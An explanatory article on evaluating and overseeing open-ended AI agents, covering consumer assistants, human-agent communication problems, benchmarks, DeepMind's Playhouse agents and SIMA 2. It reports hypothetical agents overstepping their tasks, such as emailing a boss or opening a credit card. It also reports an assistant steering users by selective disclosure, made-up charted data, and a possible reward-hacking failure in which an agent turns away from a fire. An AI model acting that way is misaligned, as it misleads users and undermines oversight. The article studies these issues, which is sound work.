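# Open-ended agents that communicate with humans: evaluation and oversight

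## What these agents are, and what it takes to evaluate and oversee them

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal and sees the results of those actions. For example, a program that opens a calendar, finds two meetings at the same hour, writes to the people involved and acts on their replies is an agent, while a chatbot that answers a question and stops is not. Computer scientists have studied agents for decades, but the earlier ones mostly ran on simpler models with well-defined inputs and outputs. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) attributes the change to two advances. Developers now build agents on large generative models, which accept instructions in ordinary language, and they connect those models to tools such as web browsers, email accounts and programs that run code. These agents can do many things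 that nobody planned for, and many of them talk with people while they work.

### A crowded week

A user might ask a personal assistant with access to their calendar and email to sort out a week in which a work deadline, a dentist's appointment, a school play and a dinner with friends conflict. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, November 2026), a report from the Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems research community, uses a similar case to illustrate its argument.

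The *user* is the person the agent acts for. *Third parties* are the other people the agent deals with, such as the dentist's receptionist, the colleague who shares the deadline and the friends. Unlike the user, they did not choose the agent, cannot switch it off, and may not know that a program wrote to them. A *trajectory* is the full record of what the agent saw, wrote and did in one run.

The week is an *open-ended environment*, which is a setting whose tasks and situations nobody can list in advance. For example, the receptionist may offer a slot at another branch across town, or a friend may write back to ask whether something is wrong. Handling such situations requires *adaptation*, which means changing behaviour to suit an environment or a person that the agent did not meet in training. If the user moves a Friday call back to its original time, the assistant has to work out whether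 the user dislikes any change to Fridays or only needed that one call at that time, and it cannot tell from the calendar alone.

Developers also use other models to assess agents, and three kinds are easy to confuse. A *reward model* scores behaviour so that developers can train the agent on the scores. A *judge model* grades the agent's behaviour in a test and gives the grade to the tester. A *monitor* is a program, usually a language model, that reads an agent's work and flags what a person should check, and that person may still be able to step in. The same language model could do all three jobs, so the terms distinguish how its output is used.

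### How many people use them

By late 2026 such assistants were a mass-market product. OpenAI launched its version, Dots, in September for subscribers who pay $100 a month, and on 2 December opened it to those who pay $20. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without waiting for a request, depending on which accounts the user connects. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published by OpenAI, gives an example much like the crowded week, in which a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange the shifts. In another example, a dot notices that a television the user bought has dropped in price by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*,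 that the company began with a small group partly to learn how people would use the feature. Dots is open-ended in the sense that OpenAI had to release it to find out what its tasks were.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent with Muse, Meta's rival assistant, since 8 September, and that a quarter of them used it daily. Setting up an agent is a weak measure of use, though. A few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week, and just over 4 million were using it in any way, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

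Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that the agent's most common use is shopping, with an average purchase above $200. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Meta will then earn money from the seller, which complicates the idea that the agent simply acts for its user.

### A stricter meaning of "open-ended"

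Some researchers use "open-ended" to describe systems, not settings, and give it an exact meaning. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines it relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be designs, strategies, proofs or anything else. The observer sees them in order and tries to predict later ones. The observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts is ℓ(t, T), and E denotes the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold.

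- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stopped learning at any point, something harder to predict would always lie ahead.
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more of the past always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

A system that designs aircraft meets both conditions, novelty and learnability, for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds each new design surprising but understands it better for having studied the earlier ones. A television that shows random static fails on novelty, because the viewer soon learns what static looks like in general and has nothing left to discover. A television that somebody keeps switching to unrelated channels fails on learnability, because the earlier channels give no clue to the next one. Whether a system meets the conditions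 depends on the observer as well as the system. A mouse would find the aircraft designs endlessly new but could never learn to understand them, so for the mouse the same system fails on learnability.

No finite test can show that conditions hold over an endless sequence, so Hughes and colleagues add a time horizon. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. A person watching AdA train would have seen new abilities appear for about a month before the novelty levelled off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended with a horizon of one month.

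The second condition, learnability, matters for supervision. Hughes and colleagues argue that people can guide a system only if they at least partly understand what it produces, and that a system whose products outrun human understanding is no longer open-ended for human observers, because they can no longer learn to predict it. The same applies to the assistant, although nobody would claim that it meets the full definition. A user who has watched it rearrange ten weeks should be able to predict the eleventh better than the first. If not, the assistant is as unlearnable as the television with the switching channels, and the user is close to guessing when approving its plans.

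### Where communication breaks down

Bansal and colleagues examine how a user and an agent come to understand each other. They start from the idea, taken from the psychology of conversation, that two people talking need *common ground*, meaning things that each knows the other knows. People build it by checking as they go that the other has understood. The paper sorts the obstacles to building common ground with an agent into twelve problems in three groups.

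Three of the problems concern what the user must communicate to the agent: the goal, the preferences that limit how the agent may reach it, and what the agent should do differently next time. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a business trip and the agent plans a holiday with scenic flights, a resort far from the meeting and guided tours. Every booking could go through without error. Ordinary language makes these agents easy to instruct, but it also lets such a misreading go unnoticed.

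Five problems concern communication from agent to user. The user needs to know what the agent can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has caused, and whether it has reached the goal. In one example, an agent given a tight holiday budget emails the user's boss to ask for a raise. In another, an agent told to book a flight also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better fare. The researchers encountered a real case when they asked ChatGPT to chart a well-known dataset of leaves. It charted made-up data because its code-running tool had no internet access. ChatGPT could browse the web at the time, so a user who knew only that would have wrongly expected it to chart the real data.

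The remaining four problems affect communication in both directions. The agent has to help the user verify its behaviour, behave consistently, choose a suitable level of detail, and decide which past exchanges are relevant to the present one. The other demands conflict when the agent chooses a level of detail. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a user's social media and reports every draft and every change of schedule. Because there are so many updates, the user misses the notice that the agent has moved a post to coincide with a sensitive industry event.

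All twelve problems concern one user and one agent. When the agent emails the boss, the paper treats the email as something the user should have known about and leaves aside what the boss makes of it. Mirsky and colleagues cover more people, and their five challenges match the crowded week more closely.

The first is understanding people. Users state some of their preferences, and the assistant has to infer the others, notice when preferences change, and recognise when it understands a person too poorly to act. The second is managing authority and commitments. The assistant may move a routine appointment without asking but needs the user's approval to cancel an important meeting, and few users specify which actions need approval. The third is handling disagreement and explanation, which requires the assistant to distinguish conflicts of interest from disputes about facts instead of treating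 both as debates to win. If the colleague wants the deadline meeting on the evening of the school play, the two people need to negotiate, but if they only remember the deadline differently, someone should look it up.

The fourth challenge is strategic influence and deception. The colleague may exaggerate how busy Thursday is to get a slot on Wednesday. The assistant may steer the user without saying anything false, by mentioning only some of the free slots. The last challenge, which the report calls bidirectional learning, is that agent and user should both get better at working together. The assistant should remember corrections, and the user should learn when to rely on it and when to step in. This can fail even if the calendar is in order at the end of the week, for instance if the user has stopped checking the assistant's work.

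These two lists come from experience and from reading, and neither paper measures how often any of the problems occurs. The lists are most useful as things to look for.

### Why an answer key does not work

*Evaluation* means testing an agent to find out what it does. The testers choose the tasks, can run them again, and usually lose little if the agent fails. *Oversight* means watching an agent's actions and messages while it is in use, with the power to question, correct or stop it. A tester can wait until the end to grade the result, but an overseer has to step in before a mistake happens, for example before an assistant cancels the wrong meeting.

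The obvious way to test an agent is to write down the right outcome beforehand and compare it with the result. This works well in a simulation, because the designers built the whole simulated world and know how it should look afterwards. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, briefly surveys such tests. One of them, WorkBench, gives agents 690 workplace requests and checks whether five databases end up in the expected state. Another, AppWorld, has agents work with nine imitation apps and also fails those that make changes nobody requested.

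An everyday task can have several acceptable answers, and those answers can change over time. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a backpacking bag under $75, where several products qualify and prices change. The benchmark therefore fixes the standard of success and accepts any answer that meets it. Human curators wrote about eight criteria for each of its 77 tasks before any agent ran. If the task is to recommend a flat to rent, a program checks the arithmetic of the monthly cost, a second check compares the stated rent with the listing page that the agent cites, and a judge model scores the quality of the recommendation on a five-point scale. The best agents met the standard on 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). Across all 23 combinations of agent and model, the share was 32.30%.

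Two further results indicate how far such scores can be trusted. Huang and colleagues had two people independently score 72 pieces of work and compared their scores with the judge model's, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The people agreed with each other at 0.642 and with the model at 0.628. The model is therefore about as good a judge as a second person, although the two people were themselves some way from full agreement. The researchers also rescored finished work after 30 days and found that the average had fallen from 68.98% to 61.42%. The work was the same, but the web had changed, and claims that were true when the agents made them were no longer supported. This is a reason to check a personal assistant's plan shortly before the user acts on it.

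Companies now run tests of this sort on their own products. OpenAI's *LifeVal*, from November 2026, covers tasks from finding childcare to doing government paperwork. OpenAI has used it to compare what its models cost to run on everyday errands.

For oversight, the key would have to be a list of forbidden actions, which is even harder to write. Bansal and colleagues point out that in an open-world setting it may be impossible to define harm precisely or list every harmful behaviour, and that a generative model can find a solution containing a harm nobody had thought of. A rule against spending over $100 would not have stopped the email to the boss. The overseer cannot always compare the outcome with the goal instead, because the user may be unable to say in advance what a good week looks like.

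The usual solution is to have the agent ask for permission, as Dots does before it starts that refund. This rule is sensible for purchases but has limits as a general method. Mirsky and colleagues point out that repeated requests wear users down, and that passing a decision to a person doesn't help if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. Someone or something still has to choose which actions need a person's attention, and that choice can also be wrong.

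### Lines of research

Research on these agents follows several lines, each addressing part of the difficulty. Some researchers aim to build agents that can learn in environments their developers never trained them on. SIMA 2, for example, practises in unfamiliar video games on tasks it sets itself. Others have agents learn from human judgement. People rate or compare what an agent does, often while interacting with it live, which is called *interactive evaluation*, and developers train a reward model on those ratings and comparisons. Researchers also study how an agent can negotiate agreements with people whose interests differ from its user's, and how far it may distort the truth in doing so.

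Studies of joint work with a person examine when an agent should act, ask or hand back control. Researchers in robotics and planning had taken up these questions well before language models. Researchers also run live trials with real people, because a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user in a test, can expose failures but cannot provide evidence about human trust or learning. Others build monitoring programs that read long trajectories and pick out the few decisions a person should see. The newest studies test whether human overseers can judge the agents they work with, including one study with 50 analysts.

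## Agents in a virtual house, judged by people (DeepMind's Playhouse)

Between 2020 and 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built agents that moved around a simulated house, handled the objects in it and chatted with people by text. Nobody could write a program to decide whether an agent had done what a person meant by "put the ball near the box", the way a program can decide who won a game of Go. Because the team had no such automatic score to train the agents on, people judged them, at first to measure how good they were and later to train them.

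### Setters and solvers

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version, a single L-shaped room called the Playroom. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Playhouse, which has several rooms, such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. The software rearranges the rooms, furniture and toys for every session. Two players share the space, each steering a robot body. The *setter* looks around and types an instruction or a question, and the *solver* tries to carry it out or answer it. The setter is like a user, except that the setter is in the room and watches the solver work.

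The team paid people to play both parts to collect examples. A prompt gave the setter a type of task, such as asking the solver to lift something, and the setter made up the wording. In one session, a setter who was looking at a red toy aeroplane asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver lifted a blue keyboard, which was also next to the table, and the episode counted as a success. Although the house holds a limited stock of toys, the Playroom sessions alone produced 610,608 episodes and 320,144 different setter utterances, which nobody could have listed beforehand.

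### Learning by imitation

The team could have put an untrained agent in front of people and rewarded it whenever they approved. But if an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, people have to watch about 1,000 attempts before they see anything to approve of. The agents therefore started with *behavioural cloning*, a simple form of imitation. At each moment t of a recorded human game, the agent receives everything the person had seen and read so far, written o≤t, and assigns a probability π to each possible action. Training reduces the penalty

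−ln π(a_t | o≤t),

where a_t is what the person actually did. If the agent gave that action a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, and if it gave it 0.05, the penalty is 3.0.

An agent trained this way learns only about situations that people got into. A mistake may put it in a situation that no person reached, where it is likely to make another. In 2020 the team reduced this problem by also letting the agent practise, with rewards from a second model that had learned to tell the agent's play from human play. People who watched recordings judged the agent trained only by imitation successful in about 20% of episodes. The best agent, which also had other training aids, succeeded in 57%, and human solvers in more than 90%.

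By 2021 the team had more data and a better design, and dropped the practice stage. The new agent, the Multimodal Interactive Agent (MIA), learned from 2.94 years of recorded play. It succeeded in over 70% of live interactions, 75% of the human rate. It asked clarifying questions and tidied a room without a researcher telling it to.

Two experiments tested adaptation. The team removed every episode containing an orange duck from the 2020 training data but kept other orange objects and ducks of other colours. The resulting agent could lift an orange duck on request almost as well as one trained on all the data. New words were harder to learn. MIA needed about an hour of human demonstrations to learn the verb "to clear", meaning to take everything off a surface, and up to 12 hours to deal with a drum, an object it had never seen.

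### Why the cheap tests were not enough

The standard test was interactive evaluation. A person, called the setter, gave the agent instructions for five minutes at a time and reported whether each one had succeeded. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) criticizes this test because each agent needed about 2,200 episodes, or more than 180 hours of live play. Setters also tended to give weaker agents easier instructions, which made those agents look better than they were.

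Two other measures were easier to run. One was the agent's *log probability*, which is the imitation penalty with its sign reversed, calculated on human recordings kept out of training. It takes almost no effort to calculate, but it gives every moment the same weight. Players in the Playhouse were idle about 69% of the time on average, so an agent can score well by predicting when people do nothing, even if it reaches for the wrong toy. The 2020 agents that had practised were worse than the pure imitators at predicting human actions, yet they completed more tasks.

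The other was a set of *scripted probe tasks*, in which a program gives an instruction and checks the result, so someone has to define success exactly. In the 2020 version, lifting an object meant raising it above one metre, even if the object was a table. Questions about colour had a fixed list of acceptable answers, and an agent that replied "sky blue" could fail because that phrase wasn't on the list. When the team corrected the scoring rule for counting tasks, scores changed by up to 30%.

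### The Standardised Test Suite

The team's compromise was the Standardised Test Suite, which keeps the human judgement but removes the live conversation. It has five steps.

1. Choose the scenarios. Researchers searched a month of recorded play between people and picked 160 episodes, ten in each of 16 categories. They included easy and hard cases, and none of the episodes had served as training data.
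2. Replay the context. The simulator restores the house as it was and replays the start of the episode. The agent sees and reads what the human solver did, and its body repeats that person's movements.
3. Hand over. At a chosen point, for instance just after the instruction, the replay stops and the agent takes control.
4. Record the continuation. The agent acts for a fixed time. It gets ten attempts at each scenario, which makes 1,600 recordings per agent.
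5. Mark the recordings. People skim each video and place one marker at the first success or the first failure. The agent's score is the percentage of successes.

In one scenario, the agent must use a pillow to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. In one failed attempt, it picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it. A researcher watching the recording can tell that the agent handled "touch" and "yellow candle" but not the way the parts of the sentence fit together, which a failure rate alone wouldn't show.

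The suite took less than a sixth as many human hours as interactive evaluation. With 25% fewer markers, the team could test 5.5 times as many agents a month.

### How closely the rankings agreed

Researchers mostly use such a test to choose between versions of an agent, so it should put them in the same order as live trials would. *Rank correlation* measures this. It ignores the scores themselves and compares positions. The version the team used, Spearman's, is

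r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks (the formula assumes no ties). A value of 1 means identical orders, −1 means exactly opposite orders, and values near 0 mean that one order is no guide to the other. Here are five made-up agents.

| Agent | Live success | Live rank | Suite score | Suite rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
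| A | 82% | 1 | 66% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 78% | 2 | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 65% | 3 | 52% | 3 | 0 |
| D | 40% | 4 | 25% | 5 | 1 |
| E | 31% | 5 | 30% | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so r = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The suite separates the good agents from the bad ones but puts both closely matched pairs in the wrong order. If another measure swapped the bottom two and reversed the top three, so that C came first and A third, the sum would be 10 and r would fall to 0.5.

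The real suite had a rank correlation of 0.81 with interactive evaluation, compared with 0.64 for the scripted tasks and 0.46 for log probabilities. The made-up table is therefore a fair illustration of a correlation of 0.81, where the suite can spot a clear improvement but may get a small one wrong. The significance levels given with the two lower figures imply that the comparison covered only about 20 agents, all related to MIA. Some of the gap between 0.81 and 0.64 could be due to chance, and a different family of agents might give different figures.

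### Training on marked moments

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, November 2022) used human judgement to train the agents as well as to test them. People compared moments within a single session. The usual method at the time was to ask people which of two attempts at the same task was better, which works for two summaries of one article. But the team found that two free-form Playhouse sessions, with different rooms, conversations and tasks, were too unlike each other to compare.

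Markers watched recordings and clicked on points where the solver had made progress towards the setter's goal or moved away from it. If the task was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck earned a positive mark and wandering into another room earned a negative one. Knocking over other objects also counted against the solver, so the marks covered some side effects. Asking a relevant question, such as which of two balls the setter meant, earned a positive mark. The team collected about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes.

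The reward model takes a session up to moment t as input and outputs a number U(x≤t), called its *utility*. Training uses two moments from the same session, t₁ and a later t₂, and the marks between them.

- If all the marks are positive, the penalty is −ln σ(U(x≤t₂) − U(x≤t₁)).
- If all are negative, it is −ln σ(U(x≤t₁) − U(x≤t₂)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. Training leaves out pairs with mixed marks between them. Where there are no marks, a third penalty discourages changes in the utility.

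Suppose the model gives a utility of 0.4 just before the solver picks up the duck and 1.6 just after. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 0.77, so the model predicts a 77% chance that a person would prefer the later moment. If the person marked the pick-up as progress, the penalty is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26. If the person marked it as a mistake, perhaps because it was the wrong duck, the penalty is −ln 0.23, or about 1.46, and training moves the two utilities towards the opposite order.

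The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, U(x≤t+1) − U(x≤t). These changes add up to the utility at the end of the session minus the utility at its start. So an agent that keeps picking up the duck and dropping it gains nothing overall, as long as each drop lowers the utility by as much as the pickup raised it. Training started with an imitation agent, which practised in replayed sessions while it continued to imitate people.

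In live trials the new agent succeeded 89% of the time, which is 93% of the rate for people in the same role (about 96%). It did better than the agent trained by imitation alone and finished sooner. The team also trained an agent directly on the scripted tasks, using their programmed rewards. That agent did well on those tasks but poorly when people judged its responses to instructions from real setters.

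The team then repeated the cycle on one task, building towers. People marked the improved agent's attempts, and the team trained the reward model on the new marks. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports success rates of 28% for the imitation agent, 57% after one round, 72% after two and 61% for people. The human figure probably understates what skilled players can do, since on the original test suite average human players scored about 73% while experts could get close to 100%.

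### What happens after the agent speaks

The biggest gap in the Standardised Test Suite is that the setter stands still and says nothing after the hand-over. If the agent asks which ball the setter wants, it gets no answer, and it cannot hand the setter anything. The suite can therefore test whether an agent asks a sensible question but not whether it can use the reply, which matters at least as much for an agent that works with people. The team considered splitting a conversation into several scenarios, one for each turn, but each scenario would begin from what a human solver had said and done, and the agent might never have reached that point by itself.

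Training had the same gap, because a replayed setter cannot react. The team tried to fill it by training solvers with a second agent that had learned to imitate setters. These solvers did as well in live trials as those trained on replays, but worse on the hardest scenarios in the suite. Later tests of customer-service agents also replaced the person with a simulated user.

Human marks have a different weakness, because people find it easiest to judge what has just happened and the reward model counts every mark equally. For example, emptying a box onto the floor may look like a mistake even when the toy the setter wants is at the bottom. The team warned that an agent trained on such marks may avoid a step that people usually mark as a mistake, even when the agent can't reach the goal without it.

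The marking also takes a lot of people's time. At five minutes each, the marked episodes amount to about 30,000 hours of recordings, although markers could skim them. People have to mark new episodes as the agent improves, because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to its training data. The second round of tower building took another 66,000 episodes for that task alone.

### Whose "near"?

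One of the scripted tasks in 2020 was to put one object near another, where "near" meant within one metre. People attempting it were not told this definition or whether they had passed. They succeeded only 65% of the time, and many of those who failed presumably thought they had finished.

Human judges don't need an arbitrary cutoff of a metre, but they disagree with each other. When several people rated the same episode of a human solver in 2020, individual ratings matched the majority 87.56% of the time. The team did not separate real differences over words like "near" from carelessness. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* later gave some idea of the mix by reporting a review of 100 human attempts at the test suite that markers had failed. In 59, the player was at fault, most often for not attempting the task. The other 41 failures were due to the marking: 11 were plain errors, 15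 were ambiguous, and in 15 the marker had been strict, for example by rejecting a row of potted plants because some lay on their sides.

The reward model turns such disagreements into smaller differences in utility. Suppose 70% of markers would call a placement progress and 30% would call it a mistake. The average penalty is lowest when σ of the utility difference equals 0.7, which makes the difference ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With 95% approval it would be about 2.9. The agent therefore learns to prefer placements that almost everybody accepts, which is sensible for strangers. But the model has one utility for everyone, so it cannot represent two groups with different standards. Most of the 2022 recordings had only one marker, so the data seldom show where markers would have disagreed. A user with an unusual idea of "tidy" would get the majority's version and have to correct the agent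 each time.

### What later work kept

The 2022 training study kept the suite's method but replaced the scenarios with 162 harder ones, taken from sessions in which people had tried to find tasks the agent would fail. It still treated live interaction as the final test. SIMA 2 still trains in the virtual house.

The team hoped to replace the human markers with a model, as EverydayBench has since done for part of its scoring. In an early attempt, described in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the team trained a judge model on human ratings of human play. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 62% on the best agent's episodes, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet its estimates of different agents' success rates followed the human figures closely, with an R² of 0.923 (1 would be a perfect fit). Errors on single episodes can largely cancel out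 over thousands of them. A judge model like this can therefore help a developer choose between two agents, but it is little help to a user who wants to know whether an agent did a particular job properly.

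## An agent that sets its own practice tasks in new games (SIMA 2)

Marking recordings took up much of the human effort in the Playhouse. Models can do that work for SIMA 2, a later DeepMind agent. When the agent enters a game it has never seen, one model gives it tasks and another scores its attempts. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) tests how well the agent handles unfamiliar games before and after this practice.

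DeepMind had already tried generating endless practice in XLand, a simulated playground from 2021. Software created new worlds and games and picked ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agents. Each goal was a combination of simple relations, such as one object being near another, so a program could always compute the reward. Commercial video games seldom give outside software the access it would need to do this. For example, a game may show a burning campfire on the screen, but another program has no direct way to tell whether the fire is out.

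### From the screen to the keyboard

The first SIMA (Google DeepMind, March 2024) followed short instructions such as "climb the ladder" in several commercial games but could not reply. The team built SIMA 2 from Gemini Flash-Lite, a version of Google's Gemini model that is less capable than Gemini Pro but fast enough to play in real time.

The agent receives an instruction and a stream of video frames. Its history contains these frames, earlier messages, and its own reasoning and replies. It outputs text in a fixed format, which a simple program turns into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements, or into a message to the user. Some of the text is reasoning that only the agent uses. If a user says "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato", the agent reasons that the red house down the street must be the target, replies, and walks there. It sees the same screen as a human player and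 has no access to the game's internal data.

Most of the training data came from recordings of people playing. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards, while others worked in pairs like the Playhouse's setters and solvers. The recordings contain no reasoning, so the team had Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue for a small number of good ones, to fit what the player had seen and done. SIMA 2 therefore learned to explain itself from explanations that a model wrote afterwards. The paper doesn't test whether the agent's stated reasons match what drives its behaviour, which a user would want to know before relying on them.

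A model that trains only on key presses can lose abilities it started with, including the ability to hold a conversation. The team mixed ordinary Gemini training data with the gameplay to prevent this, but it only partly worked. Compared with a Gemini model without the game training, the finished agent scored 8.4% lower on a coding test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on hard science questions. The paper calls these losses modest, although losing nearly a fifth of the science score is noticeable.

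Without game training, though, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks, and the larger Pro model in 7.0%. The team concluded that skilled control has to be trained separately. That conclusion may already be out of date. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations from 2026 in which unmodified versions of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 sent low-level commands directly to robots. It is unclear whether the models' general training had included robotics data.

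In a final stage, SIMA 2 practised tasks in its training games, and programs checked the results. New games don't have such programs, and the self-improvement loop is meant to fill that gap.

### One task through the loop

SIMA 2 had no prior training in ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village, but it learned tasks there, such as extinguishing a campfire. In the full loop, a task like this passes through three models.

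The *task setter* is a Gemini model prompted to suggest a task the agent can probably do from where it stands. If there is a lit campfire nearby, the task setter might tell the agent to put out the fire. The system records a video of the agent's attempt. The reward model, also a Gemini model, scores the video from 0 to 100 based on whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. An attempt in which the agent circles the fire and opens a menu might get 20, and one in which it finds the right key and the flames disappear might get 85.

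The team stores the scored attempts and trains the next version of the agent on them. The paper does not specify whether the training discards low-scoring attempts or only gives them less weight. The task setter can use the scores to assign more practice where the agent is weak. SIMA 2 at first struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which is unlike the menus in its training games, but learned to use it after the task setter concentrated on that skill.

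The team ran three experiments with parts or all of this loop.

- In the first, people supplied a fixed list of ASKA tasks, including the campfire, so that only the scoring was automatic. SIMA 2 began with scores above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks and ended above 50 on all of them. Its average passed that of people who had played ASKA for several hours.
- The second added the task setter. Afterwards a person started a new game and told the agent what to do at each stage. It built a shelter within an hour, and got much further than SIMA 1 or the version of SIMA 2 that had not practised.
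- The third took place in worlds made by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates a scene from a description and lets a player move around in it. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, for example by looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural landscapes where it had not practised.

### Familiar and unfamiliar games

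The team compared SIMA 2, before any of this practice, with SIMA 1 and with people. SIMA 2 had trained in three research environments, including the Playhouse, and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim. Tests in these environments and games started from saved positions that were not in the training data. The *held-out* games, which were not used in training at all, were ASKA and Minecraft. The Minecraft test used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo benchmark, each in 15 different starting worlds.

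The test for success depended on the game. In the research environments and Minecraft, a program could read the true state of the world, such as whether the player had wood. In the commercial games, programs checked for on-screen text, pixel colours or the agent's key presses. For many tasks, the text had to stay visible for several seconds, which made it harder to pass by accident. The agent also failed some tasks if it kept acting after it had finished. Where a program couldn't easily judge a task, five people rated each video.

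| Games | Who or what decided success | SIMA 1 | SIMA 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | Programs or human raters, depending on the task | About half of SIMA 2's average | Close to people | Experienced players, somewhat ahead |
| ASKA | Programs reading the screen | Mostly basic tasks, such as opening the map | More than 10 points above SIMA 1 | About 32% on first attempts at 25 tasks |
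| Minecraft | Programs reading the game state | Completed 2 of 50 kinds of task | Completed 26 of 50, and more than 10 points above SIMA 1 | About 19% on first attempts at 16 tasks |

The two Minecraft figures, 26 of 50 and 19%, are not comparable. The first seems to count the kinds of task that SIMA 2 completed at least once in 15 starting worlds, while the second is a success rate. The human players were also new to the game, whereas Gemini had learned a lot about Minecraft from its general training. ASKA is a cleaner test because it only became available in June 2024.

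The team counted only people's first attempts because players learned the mechanics within two or three tasks and were no longer beginners. This is a reasonable way to compare starting points, but it doesn't measure how quickly people adapt. SIMA 2 has a short memory of what it has just done, and its lasting gains in ASKA came from repeated rounds of training. When they failed, people more often ran out of time (some limits in the training games were as short as three seconds), while the agent tended to explore badly.

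### Examples without scores

The paper gives only examples of SIMA 2's conversation. In No Man's Sky, a user asks the agent to check some egg-shaped objects and report what they are made of. It walks over to one, reads the text on the screen and answers that they appear to be plants containing carbon. In other examples, the agent follows instructions in French or in emojis, and finds a tree after the user sketches one. Working with the more capable Gemini Pro, it plays a guessing game in which it explores the world and asks the user questions. The paper also describes SIMA 2 as able to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, but does not report how often it does so or how often the question helps.

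The same goes for some of the most unfamiliar settings. A person guided SIMA 2 through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game with a suction tool unlike anything in its training. The team also demonstrated SIMA 2 navigating Genie 3 worlds before it had practised there. These examples show that the agent can do such things at least once.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes working with the agent as "more like collaborating with a companion" than giving commands, but this is the developers' own impression. The Playhouse team treated live trials as the final test of an agent, but the human raters for SIMA 2 watched recordings. Their scores therefore cannot show whether a person talking with the agent can correct it or understand what it is about to do.

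### The model that keeps score

If the reward model scores attempts wrongly, the agent learns the wrong thing. The team adjusted the model's rubric until its scores matched people's choices between pairs of recordings. But the paper describes the set of comparisons only as small, and doesn't report how often the model and people agreed or any check on recordings that weren't used in the adjustment. The Playhouse team did measure the accuracy of its early judge model.

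The reward model's errors matter more when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose a reward model passes 90% of real successes and 10% of failures. If the agent makes 1,000 attempts at a task it already does half the time, the model passes 450 successes and 50 failures, so 90% of the passes are genuine. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, the model passes 45 successes and 95 failures, so only 32% are genuine. The model's passes are therefore much less reliable for the new skills that the loop is supposed to teach.

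Consistent errors are worse than random ones because they do not cancel out over many attempts. If the reward model passes every video in which the campfire leaves the frame, the agent can learn to turn away from the fire.

The ASKA scores cannot rule out this kind of learning, because the same model supplied the rewards and graded the improvement. The team already had programs for testing ASKA, but the paper doesn't report the improved agent's scores on them. Passing the human average is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the rubric penalises unnecessary actions and a person who stops to look around may lose points. The shelter is better evidence of real learning, because the game determines whether the player can build one. But it is only one demonstration, and a person chose the instructions. The Genie 3 results depend entirely on the reward model.

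Other researchers avoid the problem by choosing tasks that a program can check. *GTAGym* (2026) turns missions from Grand Theft Auto V into tasks and checks success using the game engine's data, although the agent still plays from screenshots. *Player-1* (2026) reviews several methods that create artificial practice tasks along with a way to verify success. These rewards are harder to exploit, but someone has to define success exactly, which was difficult for "near" in the Playhouse.

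### Later game-playing agents

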